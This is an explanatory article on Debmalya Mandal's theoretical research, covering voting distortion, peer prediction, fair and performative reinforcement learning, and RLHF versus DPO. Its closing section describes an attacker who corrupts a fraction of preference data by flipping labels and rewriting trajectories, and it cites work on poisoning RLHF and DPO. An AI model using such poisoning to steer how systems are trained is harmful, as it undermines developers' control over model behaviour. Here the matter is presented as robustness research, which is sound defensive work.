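# Debmalya Mandal's research on robust and strategyproof learning from human feedback

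## Mandal's background and early work on voting and honest reporting, to 2021

Debmalya Mandal is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Warwick who works on the theory of artificial intelligence and machine learning. According to Mandal's personal site, Mandal completed a doctorate at Harvard under David Parkes, then held postdoctoral positions at Columbia University's Data Science Institute, with Daniel Hsu as mentor, and at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, with Goran Radanovic. Mandal's Warwick staff page lists three current research directions: fairness guarantees for the decisions that AI systems make; reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, particularly where deploying the system changes its surroundings; and how to align or incentivize large AI systems to achieve desirable outcomes.

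Mandal's views on alignment are publicly known only from technical papers and research pages. The papers treat alignment as a design problem, asking how much a designer can guarantee when people disagree about what a system should do, some of the data they supply may be wrong, and some of them may misreport to get their way. Mandal has worked on incentives from the start. The earliest papers he lists in *Publications*, from 2014 and 2015, concern auctions, crowdsourcing and ways to encourage participation in online educational forums, and Yadati Narahari co-wrote all of them. Two later lines of work bear most directly on learning from human feedback. One measures how much voters must reveal before a good collective choice is possible, and the other designs payments that make honest reporting worthwhile.

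### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgments of its outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. First, human labelers see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward function, which scores each response, so that the scores predict the labelers' choices. Finally, they adjust the model to produce responses that score highly.

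Fitting requires an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this model of preferences as a useful approximation that often works well.

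In the final step, developers maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response relative to the other by about 1.1 when β is 1 and by about 148 when β is 50. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that errors that look minor in the fitted reward can grow large in the finished system.

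Mandal's papers on human feedback use more general terms. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly by drawing one at random. For a chatbot answering a single prompt, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action. When one decision leads to another, the standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states after each action. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which Mandal co-wrote, studies labelers who misreport and models each labeler with a separate reward function. A labeler's utility from a policy is the expected total reward under that labeler's function. Social welfare is the average utility across all labelers.

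Standard RLHF fits one reward function to everyone's comparisons, even when labelers disagree. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the shape of the reward function, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn labeler prefers the response to a randomly drawn competitor. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule, so fitting a reward is a kind of election, and as with any election, we can ask how good the winner is for the voters.

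### Distortion, and how much voters must reveal

Suppose 100 voters choose between A and B, and each divides one unit of value between the two. Fifty-one voters value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49. The other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the majority vote with a total value of 51 × 0.51, or about 26. B's total is about 74, roughly 2.8 times as much. The ballots record which option each voter prefers, but not by how much.

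Distortion is the largest value this ratio can take, over all the values voters might hold, when the best achievable welfare is divided by the welfare of the option a rule selects. For majority rule with two options, distortion is 3. The ratio in the example is close to 3, and it gets closer as the majority shrinks toward half of the voters and its members become nearly indifferent between the options.

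Whether reward fitting shares the weakness depends on how people make their comparisons. If each of the 100 voters always marks the option they like better, the fitted reward puts A ahead by about 0.04, and hard optimization then favors A. If each voter instead chooses noisily, following the Bradley–Terry model with their own values as rewards, the near-indifferent majority splits almost evenly, the minority picks B 73% of the time, and B wins about 61% of all comparisons. The noise makes the results depend on how strongly voters prefer an option, not just which one they prefer. Real labelers may or may not be noisy in this way.

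The problem gets much worse with more options. Even if every voter submits a complete ranking of m alternatives, the best deterministic rule has distortion of order m², and a rule that picks its winner partly at random cannot get below order √m, as *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) recounts. These results assume ranked ballots. In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (2019), Mandal, Ariel Procaccia, Nisarg Shah and David Woodruff made the ballot part of the design and asked what distortion is achievable if each voter may send only a given number of bits.

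In their framework, a voting rule consists of a question put to every voter and a method for choosing a winner from the answers. The number of bits an answer takes is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. With 100 alternatives, naming a favorite takes about 6.6 bits, approving or rejecting each alternative takes 100, and ranking them all takes about 525. Each voter's values sum to 1, so no one can dominate the total by claiming enormous stakes.

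Their main rule, PrefThreshold, asks each voter to name their t favorite alternatives and choose a range for the value of each from a short list. It credits each named alternative with the top of its range, adds up the credits and elects the alternative with the highest total. The smallest useful version needs one more bit from each voter than an ordinary vote. In the example above, it would ask each voter to name a favorite and say whether its value exceeds 0.71. The 51 supporters of A say no and the 49 supporters of B say yes. A's estimated total is 51 × 0.71, or about 36, and B's is 49, so B wins.

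For m alternatives, that one extra bit lowers the distortion from order m² to order m^1.5. Naming t favorites with about log m ranges lowers it to order m/t. Giving a rough value for every alternative takes order m log log m bits and keeps distortion below a constant. A full ranking takes more, order m log m bits, and still leaves distortion of at least order √m. It uses those bits to record the order of alternatives that a voter may barely care about.

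The paper also shows that a deterministic rule has no finite bound on its distortion if the question is fixed in advance and each answer uses fewer than log m bits. With a fixed question and exactly log m bits, enough to name a favorite, even a randomized rule cannot do better than order m, which is the distortion of picking an alternative at random without consulting the voters. Randomizing the question avoids this limit. A second rule, RandSubset, uses a question about a random subset of the alternatives and achieves distortion slightly below order m with fewer than log m bits.

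To prove that lower distortion requires more bits in general, Mandal and colleagues used a standard problem in communication complexity, the study of how much separate parties must tell each other to compute something jointly. In this problem, several players each hold a set of items and must find out whether the sets are disjoint or have one item in common. The researchers treated each player as a voter who values only the items in their own set, and values those equally. A common item then has far higher welfare than any other, so a voting rule with low distortion has to select it reasonably often, and the players could use the rule to solve their problem. Known lower bounds on the communication needed for that problem therefore imply lower bounds for voting rules. The resulting bounds did not quite match what PrefThreshold achieved, and the gap was wide for randomized questions.

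A year later, Mandal, Shah and Woodruff closed both gaps in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (2020). The table shows how many bits each voter must send to achieve distortion d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Question put to voters | Lower bound, 2019 | Best general rule, 2019 | Settled answer, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | m/d² | m/d | m/d |
| Drawn at random | m/d³ | m/d | m/d³ |

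PrefThreshold is thus essentially optimal among rules with a fixed question. The new rule for random questions uses a technique from algorithms that process data streams too large to store. The organizer publishes a set of random numbers, and each voter uses them to compress their values into a short summary. The sum of everyone's summaries is the summary of the total welfare, and the organizer can use it to draw an alternative with probability proportional to the square of its welfare, without learning anyone's full values. The rule draws about 4m/d³ alternatives and elects the one with the highest estimated welfare. If the best alternative has much higher welfare than the rest, it is among the draws with probability at least 1/d, which is enough for distortion of order d. Otherwise, a typical draw has welfare within a factor of order d of the best.

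The omitted logarithms matter at any realistic size. With a million alternatives and a target distortion of 10, random questions would reduce the number of bits by a factor of 100 if the logarithms were ignored. But the proven bound for the random rule includes the cube of log m, which is about 8,000, while PrefThreshold's logarithmic factor is about 8. Ignoring constants, the random rule therefore needs roughly ten times as many bits as PrefThreshold. Its advantage appears only for looser targets, so the result is more useful for understanding what is possible in principle than for running a vote.

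The same paper covers choosing k winners when each voter cares only about their favorite among them. The number of bits needed is divided by k, giving m/(kd) and m/(kd³). This was not obvious beforehand, because a larger committee gives voters more but also raises the best achievable welfare, against which the rule is measured.

These lower bounds assume that every voter gets the same question, and they fail badly without that assumption. Earlier work by Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia reached constant distortion with only log m bits per voter by letting voters with the same values answer differently. Mandal and colleagues defend the common ballot as natural and as the usual practice in elections. It is less natural in RLHF, where different labelers usually compare different responses, so the bounds do not carry over directly. They also concede that bits are an extremely crude measure of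 mental effort. A person may well find it easier to rank five options than to say whether one of them is worth more than 0.71 of their total satisfaction.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, chose the 2019 paper as one of 36 oral presentations from 1,428 accepted papers. The reviewers unanimously supported acceptance, but NeurIPS (2019) noted some concern about whether a voting paper belonged there and encouraged the authors to draw explicit connections to AI. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey, describes the two papers together as giving an almost complete picture of communication in single-winner and multi-winner voting. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026), which seeks low distortion with little communication when voters' costs behave like distances, cites both papers.

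### Paying for honest reports

Both voting papers assume that voters answer truthfully. Mandal's work on peer prediction studies how to encourage honest answers when the designer can pay people but cannot check what they say. The standard example is students grading one another's essays in an online course. There is no answer key, so the designer has to score each grader by comparing their grades with those of other graders.

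The simplest scheme pays two graders whenever they agree. Suppose most essays are good, and a grader who has just read a poor one thinks there is a 60% chance that the other grader will call it good. She then expects to be paid 40% of the time if she honestly reports "poor", but 60% of the time if she falsely reports "good". The graders can earn even more by agreeing beforehand to call every essay good without reading any of them.

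Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original peer prediction method in 2005. It pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's, so that each person does best by reporting honestly if the others do. But the designer must know in advance how people's judgments are related, and the method has other equilibria besides the honest one. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) adjusted the payments so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh found a different remedy for yes-or-no judgments, which is to score people across several tasks at once. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended it to more than two possible answers.

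The multi-task method, called correlated agreement, rewards two graders for agreeing on an essay that both have read, and deducts the same amount if their grades agree on two different essays. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two users agree on 60% of the tasks they share. Given how often each uses each label, they would agree on 50% of unrelated tasks by chance, so an honest user earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per task on average. A user who gives every task the same label agrees with the other just as often on unrelated tasks as on shared ones, and earns nothing on average.

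"Agreement" need not mean identical reports. For each pair of reports i and j, the method compares how often the two occur together on one task with how often they would coincide by chance:

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same task) − P(i) × P(j)

It counts the pair as agreeing whenever Δ is positive. This guarantees informed truthfulness, which means that no strategy, even one that everybody coordinates on, pays more than universal honesty, and that reporting without looking at the task pays strictly less. Some other strategies may pay as much as honesty.

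Correlated agreement assumed that all users judge alike. Mandal worked on relaxing this assumption in two ways. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) lets the tasks differ, and was motivated by reports about places in a city. Mandal's later paper with Arpit Agarwal, Parkes and Shah lets the users differ. For example, one grader may be accurate, another may give only the top and bottom grades, and a contrarian may give good grades to bad essays and fail good ones. A B from the accurate grader and an A from the extreme one can then be evidence of the same quality, and the contrarian's grades are as informative as anyone's once the designer knows to reverse them.

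Agarwal and colleagues group users by how they report and estimate one Δ for each pair of groups, rather than one for each pair of users. One of the paper's datasets has 766 workers and so about 293,000 pairs, far too many to estimate from the tasks that workers share. With 115 groups, that dataset would need 6,670 estimates. The total number of reports required grows only linearly with the number of users.

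Grouping makes the incentive guarantee approximate, because no user matches their group's average exactly. The main theorem shows that a user can gain at most ε₁ + ε₂ by reporting dishonestly, where ε₁ measures how far pairs of users differ from their groups' averages and ε₂ measures the error in estimating those averages. More data reduces ε₂, but reducing ε₁ requires more groups. If ε₁ + ε₂ exceeds what some honest user earns, the theorem no longer guarantees that careless reporting earns less than honest reporting.

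The bound can greatly overstate how much a user could gain by lying. In the paper's example with four users in two groups, ε₁ is 0.2 and an honest user earns about 0.23 per task, so the theorem allows a gain nearly as large as the payment. The true gain is zero, because payments depend only on the sign of each Δ, and here the group averages all have the correct sign.

For this reason, the authors used a tighter measure on real data. They took eight crowdsourcing datasets, with between 10 and 766 workers, on tasks such as rating websites for adult content and identifying dog breeds. With the number of groups at 15% of the number of workers, the average incentive to misreport was below 20% of the expected payment and below 5% of the largest possible payment. Twenty percent is not negligible, and some workers may have had more to gain than the average. The calculation also leaves out estimation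 error, because too few workers had done the same tasks to measure it. The authors calculated what a strategic worker could have gained under the scheme, but they did not pay workers this way to see how they would behave.

The guarantee also requires that users cannot work out who their likely partners are or coordinate on the identity of particular tasks, and that they care only about the payment. A grader may accept a smaller payment to help a friend pass, and a labeler may do the same to get a chatbot to take a particular side. Kleine Buening and colleagues later dropped payments, arguing that they are often impractical, and modeled labelers who care about the resulting policy.

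Mandal continued to work on both subjects into the next decade. With Radanovic and Parkes, Mandal studied peer prediction for long-term forecasting, where the outcome becomes known too late to be used in paying people. In a 2021 paper, Mandal, Hadi Hosseini, Shah and Kevin Shi applied surprisingly popular voting to whole rankings. People give their own answer and predict what others will answer, and the method selects the answer that proves more popular than predicted. With rankings, an informed minority can then correct a mistaken majority about the order of several alternatives.

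## Fairness and environments that respond to a policy, 2020 to 2026

Mandal's voting and peer-prediction papers treat people and their surroundings as fixed. From 2020, Mandal also worked on classifiers applied to new kinds of data, policies that must serve people with different rewards, and policies that change how people behave. The experiments use public datasets and small simulations, without language models or human feedback, so any lessons for RLHF come from the theory.

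### Fairness on data that differ from the training set

A lender that uses a classifier to approve loans may want it to approve the same share of men and women. Researchers call this demographic parity and measure unfairness by the gap between the groups' approval rates. Developers usually check the gap on the data they already have. Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, showed that a small gap on that data can grow when the data changes. They applied an existing fairness method to COMPAS, the news organization ProPublica's dataset of criminal defendants, and got a classifier with a gap of at most 0.02. Then they gave some defendants more weight and others less. Each feature, taken separately, had almost the same distribution as before, but the gap rose to at least 0.2.

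Suppose a classifier approves five of ten men and five of ten women. If each approved man and each rejected woman is counted as 1.2 people, and everyone else as 0.8, each group still counts as ten people, but the approval rate becomes 60% for men and 40% for women. This modest change in who applies opens a gap of 20 percentage points, even though the classifier is the same.

The remedy is to train for the worst case. Let w be a set of weights on the training examples that sum to 1. The researchers look for the classifier h that solves

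min over h of max over w of loss(h, w), subject to gap(h, w) ≤ ε for every w

They treat this as a game. An adversary shifts weight toward examples that the classifier gets wrong, and the learner responds with a classifier that has low loss under those weights and a small gap under all weights. The algorithm finds the weights with the largest gap by fixing each group's total weight, solving the resulting linear program, and repeating this for a grid of possible totals. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers from each round.

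A classifier can be fair under every possible weighting only if it gives everyone nearly the same chance of approval. If it approves one man and rejects one woman, for example, putting half of the weight on each produces a gap of 1 between the approval rates for men and women. The experiments used a looser version of the method than the one the theorem covers. They limited how far each weight could move, and they ran the fairness part of the algorithm for only 5 or 10 rounds, while the theorem requires a number of rounds that grows with the size of the training set.

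The four datasets had about 2,000 examples each and were used to predict income, a community's crime rate, bar exam success and reoffending. On most datasets, the new classifier's gap grew more slowly than those of three existing fairness methods as the test weights moved away from the original ones. Its accuracy on the original data fell by as much as 5–10%, which is hard to justify unless the developer has reason to expect a different population after deployment.

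### One policy for people with different rewards

Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, asked how to score a policy when n people each have their own reward function. They proposed four axioms for the score:

- Pareto optimality: a policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody scores higher.
- Anonymity: exchanging people's identities leaves the score unchanged.
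- Continuity: if a policy scores between two others, some blend of those two has the same score.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between their values for each person.

If every state offers at least four actions, the only scores that satisfy all four conditions are Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's values, and rescalings of it that leave the ranking unchanged.

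The ratio axiom is the main axiom that distinguishes Nash welfare from other welfare measures. Suppose policy X gives Ann a total reward of 8 and Ben 2, while policy Y gives Ann 4 and Ben 5. The sum is higher under X (10 to 9), but the product, which is Nash welfare, is higher under Y (20 to 16), and so is the minimum (4 to 2). If Ben's rewards are recorded on a scale ten times as large, the sum becomes higher under Y and the minimum becomes higher under X, but the product is still higher under Y.

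This is attractive when nobody knows how to compare Ann's units with Ben's. But the product needs a meaningful zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 10 to both of Ben's original totals would leave his comparisons unchanged, but it would make the product favor X, by 96 to 60. Maximizing Nash welfare in RLHF would therefore require some other way to find the zero point. Average welfare, which Mandal's later work on strategic labelers uses, doesn't need a zero point but does need a common scale.

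With n people, the Nash-optimal policy gives each person at least 1/n of what they would get from the policy that does best for the worst-off person. No better general guarantee is possible, so with 100 people, someone could end up with about 1% of what the other policy would have given them.

Mandal and Gan also studied learning a fair policy by trial and error in an unknown environment. They measured regret, the total shortfall in welfare compared with the best policy, over T episodes of H steps each. With S states and A actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret is at most n H^(n+1) S √(AT) for Nash welfare. For minimum welfare, and for a weighted sum that favors worse-off people, it is at most H² S √(AT), which does not depend on n. They also proved that regret for Nash welfare must grow exponentially with n.

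Much of that growth reflects the scale of the product, which can be as high as H^n because each person's value can be as high as H. Divided by H^n, the regret bound grows only in proportion to n. This is less reassuring if the best achievable product is far below H^n. For example, if ten people can each get half of the maximum, the product is about a thousandth of H^n. For the weighted sum, the algorithm's planning time grows faster than exponentially with the number of people. The whole analysis assumes that people report their rewards honestly.

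### Policies that change their environment

A recommender system can change what its users like, and self-driving cars can change how pedestrians cross the road. In standard reinforcement learning theory, the MDP stays the same whatever policy the developer deploys. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) lets both the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. It builds on performative prediction, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classifiers whose predictions change the data.

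Write V(π′, π) for the expected total reward of policy π′ in the environment that results from deploying π. There are then two ways for π to be the best choice:

- π is performatively stable if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π) for every π′. A developer who retrains in the current environment has no reason to change the policy.
- π is performatively optimal if V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every π′. No other policy would do better once the environment had responded to it.

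The paper gives an example with one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy plays a with probability θ, then a has reward 0.5 − εθ and b has reward 0.5 + εθ. Always playing b is stable because both actions then have reward 0.5, so switching gains nothing. The optimal policy plays a with probability 0.25. When ε = 0.2, this policy gives a reward of 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, for an average of 0.525. But it is not stable, because a developer who retrained on those rewards would drop a, and the reward would fall back to 0.5.

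The natural way to look for a stable policy is to deploy one, let the environment respond, find the best policy for the new environment and repeat. Suppose a single number x describes the policy, and each round of retraining changes x to 0.2 + 0.5x. Starting from 0, x goes to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, and approaches 0.4. Each round halves the distance to 0.4 because the slope is 0.5. With a slope above 1, x would move further from the stable point each round.

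Ordinary retraining can behave even worse, because the best policy can jump. When two actions have nearly equal rewards, a tiny change in the environment can switch the best policy from always choosing one to always choosing the other. Mandal and his co-authors therefore added a penalty. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with each later step discounted by a factor γ. In each round, the learner maximizes

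Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²

over the occupancy measures that are possible under the current transition probabilities. The squared term discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions, and makes the solution move gradually as the environment changes.

The convergence theorem also needs the environment to respond gradually. If the occupancy measure changes by some amount, the rewards may change by at most ε_r times that amount and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times. Retraining then converges to a stable solution of the penalized problem whenever

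μ = 12 S^1.5 (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (λ(1 − γ)⁴) < 1

Here μ corresponds to the slope in the example with x, and doubling λ halves μ. Once μ is below 1, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. The proof for classifiers does not apply directly, because a change in the transition probabilities also changes which occupancy measures are possible. The new proof instead uses the dual problem, whose constraints stay fixed.

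A large enough penalty thus guarantees convergence, but it also makes the learner give less weight to reward. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and transition probabilities that do not respond to the policy, the theorem requires λ above about 76,000, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 if the reward at each step is at most 1. The authors also bounded how far the result can fall short of stability and optimality in the original problem without the penalty. Both bounds shrink to zero as the environment becomes less responsive, but the bound for stability contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a million when γ is 0.9.

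In practice, the learner does not know the new environment and sees only data from the policy it has deployed, so it cannot learn much about actions that this policy never takes. The finite-sample theorem therefore assumes coverage, meaning that the best policy in the new environment visits any state and action at most B times as often as the deployed policy does. With enough data in each round, retraining then gets within a distance δ of the stable solution with high probability. The number of samples needed grows with B² and 1/δ⁴, so halving δ takes 16 times as much data.

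Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a gridworld, where a learner steers an actor toward a goal while simulated followers can override its moves. Moving carries a small penalty, overriding carries a larger one for the followers, and some squares carry a heavy one. The followers react to the learner's policy according to a formula in which a higher β makes their reactions more abrupt. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge at β = 200. At β = 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and then faster as λ increased. With limited data, larger samples brought the policy closer to the stable one. These results agree with the theory, and convergence at λ = 1 for gentler reactions suggests that the theorem requires a much larger λ than is needed. Because the followers were programmed, the experiment does not measure how abruptly real users respond.

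### Slower responses, larger problems and optimal policies

Users often take time to adjust to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024), which Mandal co-wrote, models the new environment as depending on both the policy and the previous environment. If users move half the remaining distance toward their long-run behavior in each round, they have made seven-eighths of the adjustment after three rounds. A developer who retrains after every round is therefore always learning from users who are still adjusting.

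The paper compares this with delayed retraining, which keeps each policy in place for several rounds before retraining. Its new algorithm also delays retraining, but trains on data from several of those rounds, not just the last. It therefore needs fewer samples per round, especially when the environment depends strongly on its past. In simulations, the new algorithm converged faster and found better solutions than the other two. The theory still assumes that the environment settles down if the policy stays fixed.

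The 2023 bounds grow with the number of states, so they are useless for very large problems. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, assumed that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of D known features. If the problem's other constants are moderate, each round needs on the order of D⁵/((1 − γ)²δ⁴) samples, which does not depend explicitly on the number of states. For the original setting without features, the new analysis also reduces the required penalty by a factor of S^1.5/(1 − γ)³.

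The convergence theorem assumes that any two different occupancy measures have clearly different average features, which is hard to reconcile with a small number of features, D. If an environment barely responds to the policy and has a million reachable states with two actions each, the policy can vary in a million independent ways, and 20 features cannot distinguish them all. The number of states therefore still matters through this assumption. The paper has no experiments, but it applies the theory to games in which one agent commits to a policy and others respond. In these games, its bound on how strongly the environment reacts grows exponentially with the number of responding agents, which is a problem for any system with many users.

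These papers all look for stable policies, whereas Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aimed for optimal ones. Their method deploys small random variations of the current policy and compares the results after the environment has responded. It uses these comparisons to estimate which changes would improve the policy, then takes a step in that direction. In the example with actions a and b, the comparisons could show that playing a some of the time makes b more rewarding.

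The guarantee applies when the objective includes a bonus for randomness that is large compared with the environment's responsiveness. The environment must also respond smoothly, and every policy must visit every state often enough. To get within ε of the optimum, the method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ policy evaluations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000 for an error of 0.1 and 100 million for an error of 0.01. Each evaluation means exposing people to a slightly different policy and waiting for them to adapt, so the method looks practical only where simulation can replace deployment. In the paper's small simulation, it outperformed repeated retraining both with and without the bonus.

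Mandal also lists two 2025 papers on related settings. One, with Vasilis Pollatos and Radanovic, covers corrupted feedback. The other, led by Rilind Sahitaj, covers several learners in one environment.

### Local and global stability

All the convergence results above assume that the environment does not react suddenly, so they do not cover a competitor who switches strategy when the learner's policy crosses some threshold. In the single-author paper *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Mandal asks what is possible without that assumption. The learner may deploy a mixture, drawing one policy at random for each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn.

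A mixture is globally stable if no single alternative policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability is a weaker condition, in which an alternative's decisions are tested in the states that the deployed policies visit, without accounting for the different states the alternative might visit. For a single policy, local stability means that no small change brings a first-order improvement.

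Mandal proves that a simple algorithm approaches local stability no matter how abruptly the environment responds. After each deployment, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that did well in the resulting environment, with larger changes in states that the policy visited often. After T deployments, the remaining gap is at most √(S ln A / (2T)) / (1 − γ)². With 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, this bound falls to 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward, after about 69,000 deployments.

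Mandal uses a chain of decisions to show that a locally stable solution can still leave room for large improvements. The learner must survive every stage to earn any reward. At each stage, one of two actions is safe and the other is risky. The same action is safe throughout the chain, and the environment chooses it to give the deployed policy the lower chance of survival. Suppose there are two stages and the risky action fails 50% of the time. The learner mixes two policies that choose almost evenly between the actions, with slight tilts in opposite directions, so each action is safe half of the time. The chance of survival is about 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. Always choosing the first action at only one stage does not help, because the gain when it is safe cancels the loss when it is risky. Always choosing it at both stages gives survival chances of 100% when it is safe and 25% when it is risky,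 an average of 62.5%. The mixture is locally stable, up to the slight tilts, but changing both stages together would improve it.

For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference but may change abruptly within that range. The rewards may respond to the policy in any way. A similar algorithm then approaches global stability to within a gap of γε_P/(1 − γ)³. This gap can be too large for the result to be useful. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, it is 9, while the largest possible total reward is 10.

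Mandal also proves that some gap must remain. With a limited number of observed trajectories, there are environments where every algorithm leaves an expected gap of at least order γε_P/(1 − γ). The chain example covers learners with unlimited data and shows that even the best mixture can have a gap of order γ²ε_P²/(1 − γ).

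## Learning from preferences when some data are corrupted, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Mandal and several co-authors, most of them at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, turned to learning from human comparisons. One paper compares two ways of training on comparisons. Another examines how well a system can learn after someone has tampered with some of the data. Both concern offline learning, in which the developer has a fixed dataset.

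### Training with and without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without RLHF's step of fitting a reward function.

DPO relies on the formula for RLHF's optimal policy π, which is the starting policy μ reweighted by an exponential of the reward. Here the exponential is e^(r/β), where β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from μ. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to μ, the reverse of β in Halpern and colleagues' formula. For response y to prompt x, solving for the reward gives

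r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / μ(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. DPO therefore replaces the reward with β log(π/μ) and searches for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose μ gives each of two responses a 50% chance, and labelers prefer the first 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1. With β = 0.5, the odds of the first response become e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained policy chooses it 88% of the time. RLHF and DPO both produce this result if they have unlimited data and can fit any function.

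Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the two methods when data are limited. They assumed that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features. The policy has a similar form, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P features, and these features can express anything that the reward features can. The error is the difference in true expected reward between the best policy and the learned one. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for coverage, the bounds are:

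- RLHF: βK + √(d_R/n)
- DPO: βK + d_P/(βn)

Here K measures how far the best policy is from the starting policy. The βK term is the error the penalty adds, and the other term is the error from limited data.

If β is 0.1 and the reward and policy each need 100 features, the data terms are equal at 10,000 comparisons. With 2,500 comparisons, the term is 0.2 for RLHF and 0.4 for DPO. With 40,000, it is 0.05 for RLHF and 0.025 for DPO. If the policy needs 1,000 features and the reward still needs 100, the terms are not equal until there are a million comparisons.

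The developer can also choose β. In this analysis, setting β to zero in RLHF removes the error that the penalty adds. In DPO, β cannot be zero because the data term would become infinite. The best β for DPO is of order √(d_P/n), and the resulting error is of the same order. The errors of both methods then fall at the same rate as data accumulate, so which method has the smaller error depends on whether the reward or the policy has fewer features.

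Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF has the smaller error when there are fewer comparisons than features, which they say is usually the case for large language models. But √(d_R/n) is then above 1, and because rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, every policy satisfies an error bound above 1. The bounds are therefore a weak reason to prefer RLHF in this range.

The ranking can change if no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward. If the closest one is off by up to 0.05, RLHF's bound rises by twice that, 0.1, and no amount of data removes the increase. DPO's bound also rises by at most 0.1, but its increase shrinks to zero if the developer lowers β in proportion to 1/√n. This requires the policy class to stay close to the ideal penalized policy as β falls, which is a substantial assumption because the ideal policy becomes more extreme and so may be harder to represent.

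The paper also extends both bounds to MDPs in which each action has only one possible outcome. According to the paper, RLHF should do better there when the reward is simple, because a policy may need many features even when the reward needs few. In chess, for example, saying who won is far easier than saying how to play. The paper has no experiments and calls for large-scale tests of its predictions.

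Other researchers have since modified DPO. *RoDiF* (2026), which trains policies directly on corrupted feedback, mentions DPO variants meant to reduce overfitting or computation. Mandal's work on corrupted feedback still uses the separate reward model that DPO omits.

### What an attacker can change

Developers often get comparisons from public repositories or paid crowd workers. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, asked what a developer can guarantee if some of this data is wrong. Their slides for the AISTATS 2025 conference list inaccurate feedback, subjective opinions and manipulation by adversaries as concerns.

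Each item in the dataset has two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and a label showing which one a person preferred. An attacker who has seen the whole clean dataset can change up to a fraction ε of the items in any way. With 100,000 items and ε = 0.01, the attacker can choose the 1,000 that matter most, flip their labels and rewrite their trajectories. Changing the trajectories can do more damage than flipping labels, because the developer also uses them to learn how the environment works.

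The learner must be given a value for ε, the largest fraction of items an attacker can change, but it isn't told which items have changed. A guarantee against this attacker also covers random mistakes and careless labelers, as long as they affect no more than a fraction ε of the items. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), by Nika, Mandal and co-authors, studies the attacker's side of the problem for both RLHF and DPO.

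### Estimating the reward and choosing a cautious policy

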